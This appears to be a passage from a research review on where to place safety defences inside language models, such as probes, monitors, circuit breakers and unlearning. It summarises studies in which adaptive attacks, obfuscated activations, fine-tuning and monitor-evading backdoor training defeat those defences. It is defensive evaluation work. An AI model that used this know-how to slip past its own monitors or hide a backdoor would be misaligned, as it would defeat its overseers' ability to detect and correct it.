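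The attacker should then learn which layers the defence uses, because tests that keep this secret can miss failures like the following. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a probe at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text the model reads, such as an email. At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless inputs, the probe caught every ordinary injection. It caught only 48% after the researchers optimised a suffix against it, and the model still followed the injected instructions. A separate text classifier caught 60% of the same attacks, down from 62.5%, so the suffix had mainly defeated detection at that one layer. A middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did worse, blocking 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 adaptive ones.

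The test also has to let the attacker choose the layer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment on 12 models that differed only in their random seeds. Ablating a refusal direction estimated at layer 11 at least doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in 10 of the 12. Ablating a direction from a layer and token position chosen separately for each model did so in all 12. A tester who had tried only layer 11 would have overestimated the robustness of two models. The individually chosen layer didn't give the stronger attack in every model, so both are worth trying.

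A test needs several kinds of attack because one kind can miss a weakness that another finds. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that checks the start of the model's answer. On Llama, the probe caught every attack that delayed the harmful content, but only 65% of the attacks that searched for a low probe score. The variety of attacks matters more than their number. When Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success.

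The tester should report both the average result and the worst one. A defence can have a good average even if one attack always beats it, and the worst result alone doesn't show whether a defence has a single weakness or fails against every attack. INSEP's lead, for example, grew when Brugere and colleagues counted only the most damaging attack on each defence.

Repeating the test with different random seeds guards against mistaking luck for a good site. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times and ran most attacks with three seeds on each trained model, which separates variation in the defence from variation in the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's average composite score was slightly below the undefended model's. But its standard error was 0.197, compared with 0.016 for INSEP, so a single training run could easily have put AMRA well above or well below the undefended model.

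The last step is to check that low harm doesn't come from a broken model, which is why INSEP's composite score includes answer quality. Nasr and colleagues also checked their successful attacks by hand, because an attack can fool an automated judge without obtaining a harmful answer. Monitors need a similar check. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an early-layer probe meant to detect harmful prompts was largely detecting the topic. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless collections of text with one of 0.866.

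### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add protective instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on examples of attacks. Others use a separate detector or a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search, and attempts by people. More than 500 people took part in an online contest to break the defences.

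Most of the defences failed almost completely. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that reinforce the user's instructions, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also evaded three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. We can't rank the defences by these rates, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences.

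Circuit breakers were among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. An attack trained with reinforcement learning succeeded against them on 100% of HarmBench requests, whereas the average success rate in Zou and colleagues' original tests was below 10%. The attack worked through the prompt, so keeping the weights private would not by itself have stopped it. Nasr and colleagues tried no other placement, and defences that don't involve the activations failed just as badly, so the result doesn't show that layers 10 and 20 were bad targets.

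MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. The attack search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowing about this check and 95% with full knowledge of it.

On a selected subset of tests, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them were trying, but a real deployment can also face many attackers.

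### What prompt attacks miss

An attack that changes the activations or weights can reveal abilities that prompts do not. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and tested the resulting models against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed the input vectors or the activations, one pruned weights, and three fine-tuned the model. The table gives accuracy for some of the methods on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

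| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored nearly all of the accuracy that rerouting, used here for unlearning, had removed. In a test with prompts alone, rerouting would have looked almost completely successful, and it had the best overall unlearning score, at 0.96 out of 1. TAR resisted tampering much better, but the model largely stopped working as a chatbot. Its rating for open-ended conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

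Fine-tuning was especially effective. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Some attacks trained the model on biology papers from the forget set, which may have taught it a little, but so few examples could hardly have taught it the whole subject. This suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

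A provider that never releases its weights could also tamper with its own model, by fine-tuning it, to get a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the researchers.

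But that estimate can be far too pessimistic. For rerouting, it would have been 66%, while the best known prompt attack reached 28%. The 65 models are mostly checkpoints from eight training runs on the same base model, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 separately trained models would. Che and colleagues also attacked nine models trained for refusal. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of tampering reliably predicts the success of prompt attacks.

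### Whether watching more layers helps

Monitoring several layers may not stop an attacker who can fool a monitor at one known layer. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed that attackers can reshape activations so that a monitor detects nothing while the model still behaves harmfully. They linked failures of circuit breakers and latent adversarial training to the same effect. Against harmfulness probes, their attacks could often cut detection from 100% to 0% and still jailbreak the model 90% of the time.

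Most of those monitors already averaged their scores over several layers. Attacks that used ordinary text were weaker than attacks on the input vectors but still partly evaded every probe. On a harder task, the model wrote incorrect code more often when it had to evade a monitor that detected database code.

How a monitor combines its layers may matter as much as how many it watches. An average lets an attacker offset a high score at one layer with a low score at another. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use a combination that also checks whether the layers' scores fit together. Their monitor measures how each layer changes the residual stream at the last prompt token and compares this with 200 harmless examples. The combined score is

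D = √(zᵀPz)

where z lists how unusual the change at each layer is, in standard deviations from the harmless average, and P is the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix on harmless inputs.

Suppose the scores at two layers have a correlation of 0.8 on harmless inputs. An input that scores 2 at both layers gets D = 2.1. If an attacker lowers only the second score to 0, the average falls from 2 to 1, but D rises to 3.3 because harmless inputs rarely have such different scores at the two layers. Lowering the score at one layer can therefore make the input easier to detect.

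Min and colleagues mainly tested the monitor on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. They compared the all-layer monitor with a version that used only the third-last layer. Without an adaptive attacker, one layer was sometimes enough. On Gemma-2-9B, the one-layer monitor missed 0.1% of triggered inputs and the all-layer monitor missed 0.7%. The averages were also close on Llama-3-8B, at 9.7% and 9.4%. But on Qwen2.5-7B, the one-layer monitor missed 14.2% and the all-layer monitor only 0.9%, because several backdoors produced their clearest signal in the middle of the network.

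Combining layers can also dilute a strong signal. For one backdoor in Llama-3-8B, the all-layer monitor missed 30% of triggered inputs, while the one-layer monitor missed 0.5%. The all-layer monitor also wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of harmless inputs, depending on the model, which was usually more than the one-layer monitor did.

The difference was much larger when the attacker knew the defence. Min and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama-3-8B with an extra loss term that penalised high scores from the all-layer monitor. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that got past each monitor as the weight on that term increased.

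| Weight on evasion | One-word trigger, one layer | All layers | Phrase trigger, one layer | All layers | Instruction trigger, one layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | 15.5% | 98.5% | 2% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 16.5% | 97% | 4% | 100% | 76.5% |

At the highest weight, at least 90% of triggered inputs got past the one-layer monitor for every backdoor. The all-layer monitor still caught most of them for two of the backdoors but failed on the third. The attack seems to have targeted the all-layer score throughout, so the one-layer monitor failed against an attack that wasn't designed specifically for it.

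This is good evidence that watching all layers was harder to evade in this setting. But it covers only one model, one backdoor task and one single layer for comparison. That layer may have been a poor choice for Llama-3-8B, where the best layer was often in the middle. Min and colleagues did not run adaptive tests with jailbreaks or prompt injections.

JBShield scores a prompt for toxicity at one layer and for signs of a jailbreak at another, and flags it only if both scores are high. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. But Derya and Sunar (2026) found in *Revisiting JBShield* that an attack could succeed by lowering the toxicity score alone. It succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts, or 53.4% of the 88 for which it produced a candidate. After they recalibrated JBShield on a different number of examples, the attack succeeded on about 59 of 100.

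Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares a prompt's activations with the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. It flags prompts whose 15 values resemble neither those of ordinary harmless prompts nor those of ordinary harmful ones. It relies on the model to refuse ordinary harmful prompts. Their best attack designed with full knowledge of this defence succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts and needed 13 times as many optimisation steps on average. To succeed, an attack has to suppress the refusal signal while keeping an ordinary pattern at all three layers, and these aims conflict.

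The extra layers may not explain all of the improvement, because the new defence also uses more token positions, different measurements and a different decision rule. The attacks stopped after 600 steps, and most runs used nearly all of them, so allowing more steps might raise the success rate. The new defence was also worse than JBShield against some ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58% of prompts that another language model had rewritten to sound natural, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B.

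### Where evidence is missing

The table shows what kind of test exists for each site and type of access. "Adaptive" means someone designed an attack for that defence, and "general" means testers used only attacks designed for other purposes. "Removable" means anyone with that type of access can switch the defence off, and "missing" means we found no test. For steering and monitoring, the last column assumes that the provider still runs the defence after someone else fine-tunes the model.

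| Site | Prompts | First words of the answer | Internal activations | Weight edits | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at one layer | Adaptive (small test) | Missing | Removable | Removable | Missing |
| Steering at several layers | General | Missing | Removable | Removable | Missing |
| Monitor on one layer | Adaptive | Adaptive | Removable | Removable | Adaptive |
| Monitor on several layers | Adaptive | Missing | Removable | Removable | Adaptive |
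| Circuit breakers | Adaptive | General | Adaptive | Adaptive | General |
| Refusal trained to survive damage | General | General | General | Adaptive (not INSEP) | General |
| Unlearning at one early layer | General | Missing | General | General | General |
| Unlearning in chosen weight directions | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Adaptive |

An "adaptive" entry shows only that a suitable attack exists, and most of the defences with such an entry did badly. The missing tests of steering matter most to providers of hosted models, because their customers may be able to prefill answers or fine-tune the model while the steering stays on. There is also very little evidence on how the choice of layers affects resistance to adaptive attacks. Min and colleagues compared one layer with all layers under the same attack, but nobody appears to have compared circuit breakers with one and two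 target layers in the same way.

### A controlled comparison of sites

Moving a defence to another layer usually changes something else too. A deeper target layer can let the loss train more of the network, and a target of fixed length has less effect where activations are longer. A controlled experiment would vary only the layers and keep the loss, the data, the number of trained parameters and the damage to the model's abilities the same.

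The target layers and the trained layers need separate tests. In a 32-layer model, a developer could train layers 0 to 7 and measure the loss on the stream entering layer 8, 16 or 24. The developer could then keep the target at layer 24 and train layers 0 to 7, 8 to 15 or 16 to 23. One combination appears in both sets, which leaves five versions, or 15 trained models with three seeds each. The loss should be scaled to the length of the activations at each target.

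Adapters make it easy to match the number of trained parameters. If every layer has matrices of the same shape, adapters of rank 32 in eight layers have as many parameters as adapters of rank 8 in all 32 layers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) matched parameters this way to compare training in different parts of Llama-3.1-8B. The main differences between parts largely remained, so parameter count alone did not explain them. The study covered general learning tasks such as word meanings and procedural reasoning, so its design can be reused, but it provides no evidence about safety.

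The developer should next adjust the strength of the defence at each site until every version has the same over-refusal rate and the same capability loss. Otherwise, a site could look safer only because the defence did more damage there. The developer must not use the results of the final attacks for this tuning. The attacker then chooses the best layer to attack in each version, and the developer compares the versions on both their worst and average results.

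The comparison should also include randomly chosen layers. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that circuits located before training can change as the weights change, especially those made up mainly of attention heads. A site chosen by localisation may therefore have lost its advantage over a random one by the end of training.

Random controls can also show how much of a defence's benefit comes from where it is applied. *ASGuard* (2025) describes a defence that rescales the outputs of attention heads linked to one jailbreak, which rewrites requests in the past tense. Rescaling the selected heads cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 13%, but rescaling random heads also cut it to 25%, so more than half of the reduction did not depend on finding the right heads.

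Existing studies each meet some of these conditions. Guo and colleagues compared sites for editing facts, and in one experiment they changed nearly the same number of weights at every site, about 6 million. They also tuned the learning rates without using the robustness tests. However, they ran some sites with settings tuned for another site, and their results provide little evidence about refusal because the task was editing facts.

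Dang and colleagues varied only the choice of layers in their tests of TERM, the run-time defence that responds to diffuse attention. Over-refusal varied widely and was almost total when they modified the last layer. They ranked the settings by subtracting over-refusal from the share of attacks blocked, which treats one percentage point of each as equally important. A developer who cares more about one than the other could get a different ranking.

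For training that changes the weights, Chen and colleagues' comparison of three eleven-layer blocks is probably the closest to a controlled test of placement. Most of the missing evidence could come from repeating it on a current model with several seeds, the same over-refusal rate in each version, and adaptive attacks on each version.
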